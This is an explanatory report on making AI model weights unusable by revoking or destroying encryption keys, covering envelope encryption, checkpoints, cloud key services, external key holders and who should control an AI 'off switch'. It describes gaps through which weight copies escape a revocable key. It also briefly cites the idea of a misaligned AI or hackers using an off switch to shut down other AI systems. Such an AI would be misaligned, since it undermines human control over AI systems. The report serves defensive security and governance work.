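# Locking AI model weights by revoking or destroying their encryption keys

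## What encrypting model weights does, and where the keys sit

Key revocation is a way to make an AI model unusable without erasing it. The model's owner keeps stored copies of it in encrypted form, and a short secret number, the key, decrypts them so a computer can run the model. If the owner disables or destroys the key, the encrypted copies remain on disks and in backups, but nobody can read them. Similarly, when an iPhone's owner chooses to erase all content, the phone discards its keys and leaves the encrypted data in place. A large AI model is harder to lock this way than a phone because it exists in many copies and is decrypted in the memory of the machines running it.

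### Weights and checkpoints

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the finished model uses to turn an input into an output. The research organisation RAND (2024) considered them the part of an AI system most worth guarding, because they are the product of everything that went into training. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who can read the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together), but RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. With these, the thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

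Developers commonly store each weight as a two-byte (16-bit) number, so a model with a trillion weights, or parameters, fills about 2 terabytes. The key that encrypts the file is usually 32 bytes (256 bits) long, so the file is about 60 billion times the size of the key.

Real files vary with the precision of the numbers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, yet the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at only 1.56 terabytes. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, explains the difference: the weights use a 4-bit format. At two bytes each they would fill 5.6 terabytes. (Kimi K3 is useful here only as a measure of size. Anyone can download its weights in readable form, so no key could lock them now.)

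During training, developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, often with the extra data needed to resume the run. They do this frequently because large runs often break down. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. By the paper's count, a full checkpoint takes the same two bytes per parameter, plus twelve more for a higher-precision copy of the weights and two sets of running statistics for the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

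A full checkpoint contains the model's weights, so anyone who can read one has the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved. Encrypting the finished model would protect very little if late checkpoints remained readable.

### Envelope encryption

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares a key to the combination of a safe in *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of its general guidance. Even the strongest safe gives no security against someone who knows the combination. The usual cipher for stored data, AES, is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

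Encryption doesn't protect a file if the key is stored next to it in readable form. Sending the file to a guarded central service for encryption is impractical because 2 terabytes is a lot of data for such a service to handle. The key-management service (KMS) run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, accepts at most 4 kilobytes per direct encryption request.

Cloud providers solve this with envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file. A root key, which stays inside the KMS, encrypts the data key. AWS calls its root keys "KMS keys" and Google calls them "key encryption keys", but the procedure is nearly the same:

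1. The developer's software obtains a data key, a fresh random number. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends generating it on the developer's own machine. At AWS the KMS can generate it and return two copies, one readable and one already encrypted.
2. The software encrypts the weights with the readable data key. This happens on the developer's side, so the large file never travels to the KMS.
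3. The KMS encrypts the data key under the root key, which engineers call wrapping (at AWS this has already happened in the first step). The software stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the readable one from memory.
4. When a machine later needs the weights, it sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. If the machine has permission and the root key is enabled, the KMS unwraps the data key and returns it, and the machine decrypts the file.

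Revocation acts on the fourth step. When the root key is disabled, the KMS rejects the request, and the machine has only an encrypted file and a wrapped key, neither of which it can read. According to AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, the bytes of a data key are random and unrelated to the root key, so nobody can work one out from other keys or from the account it belongs to.

The wrapped data key is stored beside the encrypted file, so every backup that includes both still needs the root key to unwrap the data key. One root key can also wrap any number of data keys. A developer who follows Google Cloud's advice to generate a new data key every time software writes data can still wrap the data keys for thousands of checkpoints with a single root key.

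The weak point is the readable data key. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, the KMS does not store, manage or track data keys after issuing them. AWS advises customers to remove the readable copy from memory as soon as possible, but the customer's own software has to do this. A machine that keeps the readable key, known as a cached data key, can continue decrypting the file after the owner disables the root key.

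*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) already applies this arrangement to model files by extending Safetensors, one of the most common file formats for weights. It gives each tensor, or array of weights, its own data key, wraps those keys under one master key, and stores the wrapped keys in the file's header. For a 32-billion-parameter model with 707 tensors, this added only about 178 kilobytes, but reading the whole model with the NumPy library took 95 seconds instead of 41. In a test on a single tensor, decryption accounted for only about 14% of the loading time, and copying and converting data in memory took up most of the rest. The cipher itself therefore does not look like the obstacle, although the prototype was tested on one server, with models far smaller than the largest now in use.

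### What a hardware security module adds

A KMS stores root keys, checks who is asking to use them, applies the owner's rules about who may use which key, and logs each use. The strongest versions rely on hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that perform the encryption internally. An HSM takes in a wrapped data key and returns it unwrapped, while the root key stays inside the device. AWS states that its root keys never leave the HSMs in readable form, are never written to disk, and cannot be accessed by its employees.

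Google sells root keys with and without hardware protection. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, software on Google's servers handles the cheaper kind. With the hardware-protected kind, the server programs that process customers' requests never have access to the readable key. Both companies are describing their own products, though laboratories test the modules against FIPS 140, a US government standard.

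Revocation fails if someone has a copy of the root key. If an administrator had once saved it to a laptop, the owner could disable the official key in the KMS, but anyone with the laptop's copy could still unwrap every data key ever wrapped under it. An HSM is meant to prevent this by being the only place where unwrapping can happen, so that disabling the key there is enough. The owner must still decide whether to use the cloud provider's HSM or one outside the provider's control, and that choice determines who can revoke the key.

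The hardware does not protect the data keys, which leave the KMS in readable form by design because other machines decrypt the weights.

### Three conditions of a copy

A copy of the weights is in one of three states: encrypted in storage, readable in the memory of a running machine, or readable somewhere the key doesn't control. Revoking the root key directly affects only the copies encrypted in storage.

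Such copies include files in a cloud storage account, backups, forgotten disks, and some stolen copies. Zhu and colleagues designed their format against an attacker who has the complete file and lacks only the keys, and revocation works well in that case. If a thief has taken the encrypted file but has not yet had the data key unwrapped, disabling the root key prevents the unwrapping, even if the owner doesn't know where the file is.

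Disabling the root key does not stop a model that is already running. The machine has unwrapped the data key, decrypted the weights and loaded them into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so it does not need to contact the KMS again. The CryptoTensors prototype, for example, decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the readable version in memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how widely used serving software such as vLLM places weights in large continuous blocks of accelerator memory and leaves them there. According to the same paper, even confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for data in use, restricts access to that memory but does not encrypt its contents. The lock takes effect only when the machine has to load the weights again, such as after a restart. Until then, somebody has to stop the machine by other means, unless its builders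 made it depend on a key that it must keep renewing.

Training machines also hold readable copies. Han and colleagues' system keeps recent checkpoint data in the memory of each machine and of a neighbouring one, so that a run can recover quickly from a crash. Encrypting the files in long-term storage does not protect these in-memory copies.

Revoking or destroying the keys cannot lock decrypted copies of the weights stored elsewhere. If someone with access to a running machine writes the decrypted weights to an unencrypted disk and takes it away, that copy can be read without the data key or the KMS. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Each time a machine loads the weights, it creates a readable copy that could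 be leaked. Encryption therefore protects a model that few machines load better than one that runs on thousands of machines around the clock.

### Locking and crypto-shredding

An owner can revoke a key by locking or destroying it. A lock makes the key unusable but preserves it so that the owner can restore access later. For example, AWS customers can disable and re-enable a root key without changing the encrypted files. Crypto-shredding, which NIST calls cryptographic erase, destroys every copy of the key, so nobody, including the owner, can ever read the data again.

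In practice the two shade into each other. When an AWS customer schedules a root key for deletion, the key becomes unusable but survives for a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the customer can cancel. Deletion thus begins as a lock and turns into crypto-shredding when the period runs out. Customers may also import a root key that they generated themselves, and AWS will delete its copy of an imported key on demand, with no wait. That looks like destruction. But if the customer kept the original, importing it again restores access, and the deletion was only a lock. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), in its July draft, makes the same point about keys in backup or escrow: a key that survives anywhere could one day recover the data. (The final text, which NIST (2025) released that September, gives cryptographic erase a dedicated set of guidelines.)

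Either form of revocation is attractive in an emergency, such as when a developer finds intruders in its storage systems or decides that a model is too dangerous for anyone to load. A single action on one root key locks every encrypted copy that depends on it, including forgotten ones. Deleting the weights would require finding every copy, and overwriting one 2-terabyte copy on a disk that writes 250 megabytes a second takes more than two hours. Customers of a cloud provider usually cannot access the physical disks, and NIST notes that cryptographic erase may be their only workable option.

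NIST requires that the data be encrypted before it reaches the storage device and that all copies of the keys be destroyed. Its guidance covers storage media in general and does not discuss AI models. Applying it to weights is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the mechanism works the same way whatever the encrypted file contains.

How useful revoking or destroying a key is in an emergency depends partly on how quickly it takes effect. NIST says that cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, but it is describing a key inside a single storage device. A cloud KMS runs on many servers, and Google Cloud says that some key changes reach them by "eventual consistency", so some servers may use the old state for a while. Revocation takes longer still to affect machines that already have the weights in memory, if it affects them at all.

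The owner also has to decide whether a lock should be reversible. An owner who locks a model by mistake, or in response to a false alarm, will want it back. But an intruder who has taken over the owner's account may be able to undo the lock in the same way. Destroying the key shuts the intruder out permanently, but the owner loses the model too.

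## Bringing every copy of the weights under a revocable key

Disabling a root key locks only the copies whose data keys it wraps. A copy under a different key, or on a disk the owner forgot, stays readable, and one readable copy is enough to run the model. An owner who wants to rely on revocation therefore has to find all the copies beforehand and put each one under a key the owner can disable. Cloud providers call this a customer-managed key. It stays in the provider's KMS, but the customer controls its use and deletion. Unless the customer asks for one, providers generally encrypt stored data under their own keys, which customers cannot disable.

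### Where the copies are

According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, RAND identified at least five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, deployment on customers' own premises, and public deployment through an API (an interface that lets outsiders query a model without receiving its weights). Each setting can hold several kinds of copies.

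Training checkpoints take up the most space. Fifty full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model total 700 terabytes. A customer-managed key can cover checkpoints in a cloud storage service or on network disks, but not those that training machines hold in memory. It can also cover the release file, which contains the finished 16-bit weights.

Quantized versions are easier to miss. These store each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on less hardware. The software that makes one reads the decrypted weights and writes a new file, which gets whatever key its destination uses. A 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter model fills only about 500 gigabytes, and RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. An owner who locked the original but missed the 4-bit file would therefore leave a usable version of the model available.

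Fine-tuned versions, which a developer or customer makes by training a finished model further, raise the same problem. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running and customising models, for example, keeps customers' fine-tuned weights in a storage bucket that belongs to AWS. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, Bedrock encrypts them under an AWS-owned key by default, but the customer can choose a customer-managed key instead. A customer who did so can later cut off Bedrock's access to the model by withdrawing its permission to use the key.

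Machines that serve a model may also keep a copy on a local disk or in ordinary memory so they can restart quickly. A root key can't cover the copy in memory, and whether it covers the copy on disk depends on the provider and how the developer encrypted the file.

The last group is copies held by outside evaluators and business partners. If a developer sends an encrypted file and keeps the root key in its own KMS, it can later refuse to unwrap the data key. If it sends readable weights, it can rely only on a contract. Another option is to send no weights, though OpenAI's version of this policy still left copies with Microsoft. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement from OpenAI that it did not distribute its proprietary weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft, and that third parties used its most capable models through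 an API.

### Gaps in disk encryption

Cloud customers can encrypt whole disks under a customer-managed key, but some disks don't accept one. Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* says customer-managed keys don't work with local SSDs, the fast drives attached directly to a server. Google's infrastructure manages the keys for those drives and deletes them when the virtual machine (the rented computer) terminates. Revoking the customer's root key doesn't lock weights cached on those drives, so the owner has to terminate the machine.

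Google also can't add a customer-managed key to an existing disk, so a developer who adopts this protection late must copy the data to a new disk created with that key and then delete the old one. The old disk remains readable under Google's key until the developer deletes it.

Microsoft lets Azure customers bring most existing disks under their own key. The main exceptions are temporary disks and "ephemeral" operating-system disks, which exist only on the host server. A setting called encryption at host encrypts both, but under keys that Microsoft manages. It encrypts a disk's cache under the same kind of key as the disk itself. A developer who keeps weights on an ordinary Azure data disk can therefore have both the disk and its cache under their own key, but revoking that key would not lock a copy of the weights on the temporary disk.

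A larger problem is that any program with permission to read an encrypted disk receives decrypted data and can write it somewhere else. The cloud providers' own copying tools routinely do this. On Google's cloud, a snapshot (a saved image) of a disk protected by a customer-managed key gets the same key unless the customer names another. But when someone creates a new disk from that snapshot without naming a key, Google encrypts the new disk under a Google-managed key. An engineer restoring a backup could therefore accidentally create a copy of the weights that the owner can't lock by revoking the original key.

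The person making the copy needs permission to read the snapshot and create disks, but apparently doesn't need permission to use the root key, because Google's instructions give that permission to a service account belonging to Compute Engine, its virtual-machine service. Copying fails once the owner has revoked the key, but any copy already made under another key can still be read.

Azure and Bedrock also allow copies that the original key doesn't control. For customers who can't switch off customer-managed encryption on a disk, Microsoft suggests copying all the data to a different disk that doesn't use it. On Bedrock, someone copying a model that is under a customer-managed key needs permission to decrypt it, but can put the copy under a different key. An owner who wants revocation to work therefore has to restrict who may copy the weights, as well as who may use the key.

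### Encrypting the weight file itself

Encrypting the file before it reaches any disk closes much of this gap, because a program that copies the file then copies the encrypted version, whether to a local SSD, an Azure temporary disk or an evaluator's server. A developer can do this with ordinary envelope encryption. Some model-loading tools, including CoreWeave's Tensorizer, also support encrypted weights, though Zhu and colleagues consider Tensorizer's key management limited.

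Their own format, CryptoTensors, adds rules about who may open the file. The rules travel in the file's header along with the wrapped tensor keys, and loading works as follows:

1. The loading software reads the header, which stays unencrypted so that existing tools can find each tensor's name, shape and position. It checks the owner's digital signature to make sure that nobody has altered the header.
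2. The software evaluates a local policy, which may require a particular device or an attestation report (evidence of what hardware and software the machine is running).
3. If the master key is held remotely, the software sends the header and this evidence to a key broker, a server that stores keys. The broker checks the signature and a second, remote policy, and returns the master key if both pass.
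4. The software unwraps the tensor keys and decrypts the tensors.

An owner can revoke access at the third step by having the broker refuse to release the master key. The local policy protects the weights much less, since someone who controls the machine could presumably modify the loading software to skip it. The owner also cannot easily tighten the rules later, because copies already in circulation carry the old signed header.

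The CryptoTensors broker returns the master key itself, whereas a cloud KMS returns only data keys. A machine that saves the master key can open every file protected by that key, even after the broker stops responding. It would be prudent to give each file its own master key and treat that key as a data key, encrypted under a root key in an HSM. Zhu and colleagues assume the broker is trustworthy and do not study how to protect it. They leave a demonstration of the whole system, with remote brokers and policy enforcement, to future work.

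In their tests, a 32-billion-parameter model fully encrypted in this format took 112 seconds to load with the serving software vLLM, instead of 8. With Transformers, another common library, it took 108 seconds instead of 21. Saving the model through PyTorch took about 150 seconds instead of 77, and reading it back that way roughly tripled peak memory use. Once loaded, the model generated text at almost the same speed as the unencrypted version, within 3% on vLLM.

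Slow loading tempts engineers to keep a decrypted copy of the weights on a local disk, and that copy would remain readable after the key was revoked.

CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of them in an 8-billion-parameter model added about 5% to the time taken to save it. Encrypting all of them still looks like the better choice for an owner who wants the file to be useless without the key. RAND warns that stealing even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for any one input. Zhu and colleagues measured time and memory, but not how much of a model an attacker could recover from the unencrypted tensors.

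### Why rotating a key does not revoke it

Many organisations rotate their root keys, replacing them on a schedule, but this does not revoke the old keys. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* explains that rotation creates a new key version for wrapping data keys from then on, while earlier versions stay active so that customers can still read older data.

Services differ in how key rotation affects existing data. Cloud Storage, where a developer might keep checkpoints, leaves each stored object under the key version that originally protected it. After a year of monthly rotation, one model's checkpoints could depend on twelve versions of the same root key. An owner who disabled only the newest version would lock the most recent checkpoints and leave the rest readable.

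On Compute Engine, a customer can move a disk to a new key version or a different root key. Google then unwraps the disk's data key and wraps it again under the new key. It doesn't re-encrypt the disk, so the change is quick and doesn't disturb running programs. Azure works similarly, and with automatic rotation it updates all the disks, snapshots and images in a group within an hour. But re-wrapping doesn't protect against someone who already has the data key.

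Suppose an intruder copies an encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key on Monday, and the owner rotates the root key on Tuesday. The intruder's copy still depends on the old version of the root key. If the intruder has also taken over an account with permission to use that key, the KMS will still unwrap the data key.

The owner can lock a stolen copy and keep their own copies working by re-wrapping the data key for the legitimate copies under a new root key, then disabling the old root key. If the intruder has already unwrapped the data key, the owner can no longer lock the stolen copy, but can still re-encrypt the remaining copies with a new data key.

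### One key per model or one key for everything

The simplest arrangement would be a single root key for all of a company's data. It would cover copies of the weights that nobody had remembered to list, and staff would have only one key to disable in an emergency. But disabling it would also stop other systems. Google's virtual machines cannot boot if any attached disk has a revoked key, even if that disk holds only logs, and Azure shuts down machines whose disks use a disabled key. Google customers can also protect databases and message queues with the same kind of key. A company that used one key for everything could lose its monitoring records and the machines its security team needed while it was investigating an intrusion. Its staff would also have good reason to hesitate before using the lock.

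Separate keys for each model avoid this, but they have to be matched closely to the copies. In an invented example, a developer has one trillion-parameter model, stored as 50 checkpoints, a release file, a 4-bit version of that file, ten fine-tuned versions and one copy at an outside evaluator. Each of the 63 files has its own data key, and four root keys encrypt the data keys. A fifth root key covers the developer's ordinary infrastructure.

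| Root key | What it covers | Size | A reason to disable it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50 full checkpoints | 700 TB | Intruder in the training storage |
| Release | 16-bit release file and 4-bit version | 2.5 TB | Break-in at the storage for release files |
| Fine-tuned | Ten 16-bit versions | 20 TB | Leak of confidential data used in fine-tuning |
| Evaluator | One 16-bit copy | 2 TB | End of the evaluation |
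| Operations | Boot disks, logs and monitoring | Varies | None in a model emergency |

If the model is judged too dangerous for anyone to load, the developer has to disable the first four keys together, not just the release key, because late checkpoints and fine-tuned versions contain nearly the same model. The simplest way to do this is with a script prepared and tested in advance.

The developer could also wrap each data key twice, first under one of the four root keys and then under one "family" key shared by all the data keys. Loading any file would then require both keys, so disabling the family key would lock all 63 files at once. A KMS can do the second wrapping directly because the wrapped keys are small. However, a mistake or outage affecting the family key would stop every version from loading. The developer would also have to encrypt the files itself, because a cloud disk takes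 only one customer-managed key.

Storing copies in several regions can require more keys. Azure requires a disk and the vault holding its key to be in the same region, so a release file on disks in three regions needs a key in each, and the script has to disable all three keys. Google allows a key in its "global" location to be used for disks in any region.

Dividing the data keys more finely limits what a leaked key exposes, but it doesn't help an owner lock the model faster, since revocation works at the top of the key hierarchy. *Tessera* (2026), a design for running models on small devices, uses one key each time a device loads a model. It suggests deriving a separate key for each layer, so that a leaked layer key would expose only that layer. CryptoTensors' tensor keys have a similar benefit.

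### Keeping the number of copies small

All of this is easier with fewer copies. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels. The second calls for centralizing all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on it. It also calls for 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a key-management system. At this level, RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies, provided the organization either prevents copies that break its security rules or regularly searches its network for them.

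The third level, meant to stop criminal groups and malicious insiders, is much stricter. The weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. Even authorised researchers get no direct read access to the weights, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability software doesn't meet this standard. Some of the experts it consulted wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

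The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with draft requirements for RAND's fifth and highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It would confine the weights to "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building and have a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Anyone moving a full set of weights between enclaves would have to carry it on encrypted physical media, which would also need to be listed in the inventory of copies. The accelerators would decrypt the weights internally, with keys that the host computer cannot reach, so host memory and local disks would hold only encrypted weights. According to the draft, current commercial accelerators still fall short of its requirements, and single-building enclaves might make training across several sites infeasible.

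RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes a narrower approach, using purpose-built facilities that only run finished models. RAND thinks they could be built with proven technology, but their limited connectivity and fixed software restrict them to uses such as national security and emergency response. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a diplomatic argument for centralization. It proposes keeping a model's weights in a few known data centres because inspectors would otherwise have to monitor every place where the model could run.

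These are recommendations, and developers' commitments are more uneven. A European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for something close to the inventory that revocation needs. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's requirements for unreleased models include an internal registry of every device and location where the weights are stored, and measures against unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices. The European Commission says that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

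The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's advice "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in the dangerous areas it has listed. Waiting until then could make revocation harder, because the developer may already have years of checkpoints and research copies to find.

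## Choosing who holds the key

When every copy of a model depends on one root key, whoever controls that key controls the model. That can include an intruder who has taken over the owner's account. Cloud providers sell five arrangements that divide control of the key differently. In the table, the customer is the model's developer, and the controller is whoever can change the key's state.

| Arrangement | Who can lock | Who can unlock | Who can destroy | What fails if the controller is offline |
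|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-owned key | Provider | Provider | Provider | Every new load of the weights |
| Customer-managed key | Customer | Customer | Customer, after a waiting period | Nothing, but nobody can lock |
| Imported key | Customer | Customer | Customer, by deleting the imported copy and the original | Nothing, until any expiry date the customer has set |
| Dedicated HSM | Customer's administrators, sometimes by vote | The same administrators | The same administrators | Nothing at first, though Google's version shuts off after 120 days without a refresh |
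| Externally held key | Customer or outside holder, each alone | Whichever of them locked it | Customer or outside holder, each alone | Every new load, once any cached data keys expire |

In every row, an outage of the provider's own KMS also stops encrypted weights from loading. The provider runs that service and could presumably refuse all requests for a key, so in practice it can lock a model on its own cloud under any of the five options.

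### Keys inside the provider's cloud

A developer cannot lock model weights by revoking or destroying a key that the cloud provider controls. AWS has two kinds of these keys. Customers can see each use of an "AWS managed" key in their logs, but they get no record of when an "AWS owned" key is used.

AWS recommends customer-managed keys stored in AWS's HSMs for most purposes. The customer's administrators decide when to disable the key, and AWS keeps the hardware running. The customer has to trust AWS to carry out those decisions. According to AWS's *Internal communication security*, several operators must sign any command that changes the HSMs' critical protections, so no single employee can weaken them.

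A customer who imports a key into AWS can lock the weights by deleting AWS's copy of the key. An intruder who controls the AWS account can't restore that copy without the original, which the customer can keep on a separate machine. The customer is also responsible for keeping the original safe, because AWS guarantees the durability only of keys it generated itself.

A dedicated HSM serves one customer. Google's version became generally available in the United States and the European Union in February 2026 (Bapat and Rad, 2026, *Introducing Single-tenant Cloud HSM to support more data encryption control*). The customer's administrators create their own control keys outside Google's cloud, ideally on physical tokens, and use them to grant or withdraw Google's access to the HSM. Withdrawing access makes every key in the HSM unusable. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* warns that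 if administrators lose so many control keys that they can't approve anything, Google can't help them regain access. The HSM then runs until its next refresh is due, then shuts off permanently.

AWS's equivalent is a cluster of at least two HSMs that the customer controls. It suits revocation because the customer can remove a key immediately and prove the removal without relying on AWS's records. Microsoft's *Control your data in the cloud by using Managed HSM* explains that customers control the keys in all the company's products but control the root of trust only in the dedicated one, Managed HSM. Microsoft cautions that even there, a global administrator of the customer's identity system can take over the list of who may use the HSM. An intruder with that administrator's account could therefore undo a lock.

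### AWS External Key Store

An externally held key never enters the provider's cloud. AWS's *External key stores* describes a system with two parts outside AWS. The external key manager, usually an HSM, holds the key and can be anywhere. The proxy is a program that sits between AWS and the key manager, and every request passes through it. When a storage service needs a new data key, the parts work together as follows:

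1. The AWS KMS generates a 256-bit data key and encrypts it with a key that stays in AWS's own HSMs.
2. The KMS signs a request and sends the encrypted data key to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the signature, applies any rules that the holder has set, and passes the request to the key manager.
4. The key manager encrypts the data key a second time, with the external key, and returns it through the proxy.
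5. The storage service encrypts the file as usual and stores the doubly encrypted data key beside it.

Loading the file requires the key manager to remove the outer layer of encryption from the data key and AWS to remove the inner one. AWS calls this double encryption. Neither AWS nor the holder of the external key can decrypt the data key alone, even if the holder has stolen the weights and the wrapped data key.

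Either side can therefore lock the model. The developer's administrators can disable the key in AWS, and the holder can turn off the proxy, which AWS describes as "a kill switch you control". Neither can undo the other's lock. An intruder who has taken over the developer's AWS account can re-enable the key but still can't load the weights while the proxy is off.

AWS assumes that the customer owns the key manager, but the customer could presumably let another organisation run it. Since the readable data key never reaches the proxy, that organisation could lock a model without being able to read it.

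Either side can also destroy the model. If someone deletes the AWS half of the key, nobody can recreate it, even with the external key, because each encrypted file key includes metadata unique to the deleted half. An intruder in the AWS account could schedule that deletion, and the developer would have 7 to 30 days to notice and cancel it. If the holder loses the external key, AWS can't recover the data either.

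The proxy can also refuse particular requests. AWS tells it which user or program made the request, which key the request is for and what operation it would perform, so the holder could let the serving machines unwrap the release key but refuse research accounts. The holder has to trust AWS to report these details correctly.

All this depends on a fast, reliable connection. AWS recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its region and the key manager. Problems typically start above 250 milliseconds, when AWS retries once. If the second attempt is also too slow, AWS returns an error indicating that the key is unavailable and the caller should not retry. For the machine loading the weights, a connection this slow has the same effect as a lock. Virtual machines that need the key can't start, and stored files can't be read. AWS excludes external keys from its availability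 guarantee.

AWS says that for most customers the greater risk to availability and latency will outweigh the perceived security benefits. An AWS product manager it quotes says customers are running their own fragile connection to something they can't do without.

That warning concerns ordinary business data. With model weights, a single unwrapped data key can open terabytes, so a delay of 35 milliseconds hardly matters to a load that takes minutes. If the holder goes offline, models already in memory keep running, and a developer who keeps boot disks and logs under other keys can still operate its machines. Training is more exposed to an outage, because a run that failed as often as Llama 3's and reloaded an encrypted checkpoint each time would need the holder to answer a key request about every three hours.

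### External keys at Google and Microsoft

Google's external keys also have two layers, and Google Cloud says that nobody can decrypt the data without both. The holder can withdraw Google's access at any time, and destroying Google's part of the key alone makes the data unreadable. An optional feature attaches a reason to every request, and the holder can refuse a request based on that reason. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, supports these keys.

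Google lets a "trusted sovereign partner" create and manage a customer's external keys. Google designed this arrangement to meet rules about where data and keys must be kept, but an AI lock would also need an outside party to hold the keys, and this is an existing commercial example.

Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* gives the key manager 150 milliseconds to answer, a stricter limit than AWS's. It advises running at least two replicas of the service, each with at least three machines. Keys used across several regions need twice as many replicas, or at least twelve machines. It also advises holders to spread changes through their systems as slowly as usability and security allow, so that a mistake doesn't take down every replica. A holder preparing for an AI emergency would have to make an exception for locking.

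Microsoft introduced external keys for Azure in 2026 as a preview that customers have to request. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, the customer can disconnect its hardware at any time to stop all cryptographic operations. Microsoft guarantees availability only up to the point where its service calls the customer's proxy. That call has a time limit of 250 milliseconds, according to *Connect to Azure*, a guide from the HSM maker Securosys. Microsoft advises customers to adopt external keys only when rules require them.

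Azure appears to lack the second layer. In Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)*, which documents another vendor's proxy for Azure, the external key wraps the data key directly, and the proxy returns the data key unwrapped. If Azure does lack the second layer, someone who held the external key and obtained the encrypted weights could read them without Microsoft's help. A developer using Azure would then have more reason to worry about giving an outsider the external key than a developer using AWS or Google.

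### Who should be able to lock a model

The cloud companies built these products for banks, hospitals and governments, and let customers decide who holds the key. For AI, that question is unsettled. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists among its open questions which authorities should control an "Off Switch" for AI and whether an international switch would need a new institution.

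The developer can probably act fastest, because it knows what the model can do and where the copies are, and it needs nobody's permission. But locking a model in commercial use costs the developer money, which gives it a reason to wait for more evidence. An intruder inside the company may also have stolen the credentials needed to unlock the model.

The cloud provider is always online and already runs the key management service (KMS). It is less able to judge whether a model is dangerous, because the KMS handles requests for keys and doesn't monitor what the model does. The provider is also not always independent of the developer. Google develops models and hosts them on its own cloud, so giving the host control of the key would leave that control with the developer.

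A regulator has no revenue at stake and could weigh dangers to people outside the company. But if it held an external key, it would have to answer requests within a fraction of a second, day and night, or hire a partner to do so.

The argument for an outside holder is that it is independent of both the developer and the host. Neither an executive under commercial pressure nor an intruder in the cloud account could reverse the holder's lock. The holder could also lock the weights when the developer's own staff were the problem.

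However, if one regulator held the keys for several developers, a fault in its systems could stop all their models from loading. A government or criminal group could also coerce an outside holder. With double encryption, a coerced holder could lock or destroy a model but not read it.

The holder's systems would also be a new target for attackers. Microsoft points out that the proxy always has full access to the HSM, so someone who stole the proxy's credentials could ask the HSM directly to unwrap keys. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that human hackers, or even a misaligned AI, could use an off switch to shut down other AI systems.

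### Threshold schemes

Sharing the key among several holders reduces the damage any one of them can do. In a k-of-n threshold scheme, any k of the n holders can use the key together, but no smaller group can. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a custody design, adds that a group below the threshold should learn nothing about the unused secrets, and that each contribution should be traceable to the holder who made it.

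The best-known method is Shamir's secret sharing. For a 3-of-5 scheme, a computer chooses a random parabola, f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the key. It gives each holder one point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and therefore s. Two points are consistent with every possible value of s, so two holders know no more about the key than a stranger does. (Real systems do the arithmetic in a finite field, where this holds exactly.)

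If the holders rebuild the key on one machine, that machine can keep a copy and decrypt the weights even if the holders later refuse. Threshold decryption, one of the applications surveyed in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019), splits the decryption key among a group. In the usual designs, each holder computes a partial result with its own share, and software combines the results without assembling the key.

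People can't approve every load of a busy model. Microsoft notes that an HSM serving cloud services typically can't require a quorum of smart cards for each unwrapping. AWS lets owners of a dedicated HSM require several approvals to unwrap with a particular key, which could suit an archived checkpoint that someone opens twice a year. For a model in daily use, it is more practical for people to vote on enabling or disabling the key and for machines to handle the requests in between.

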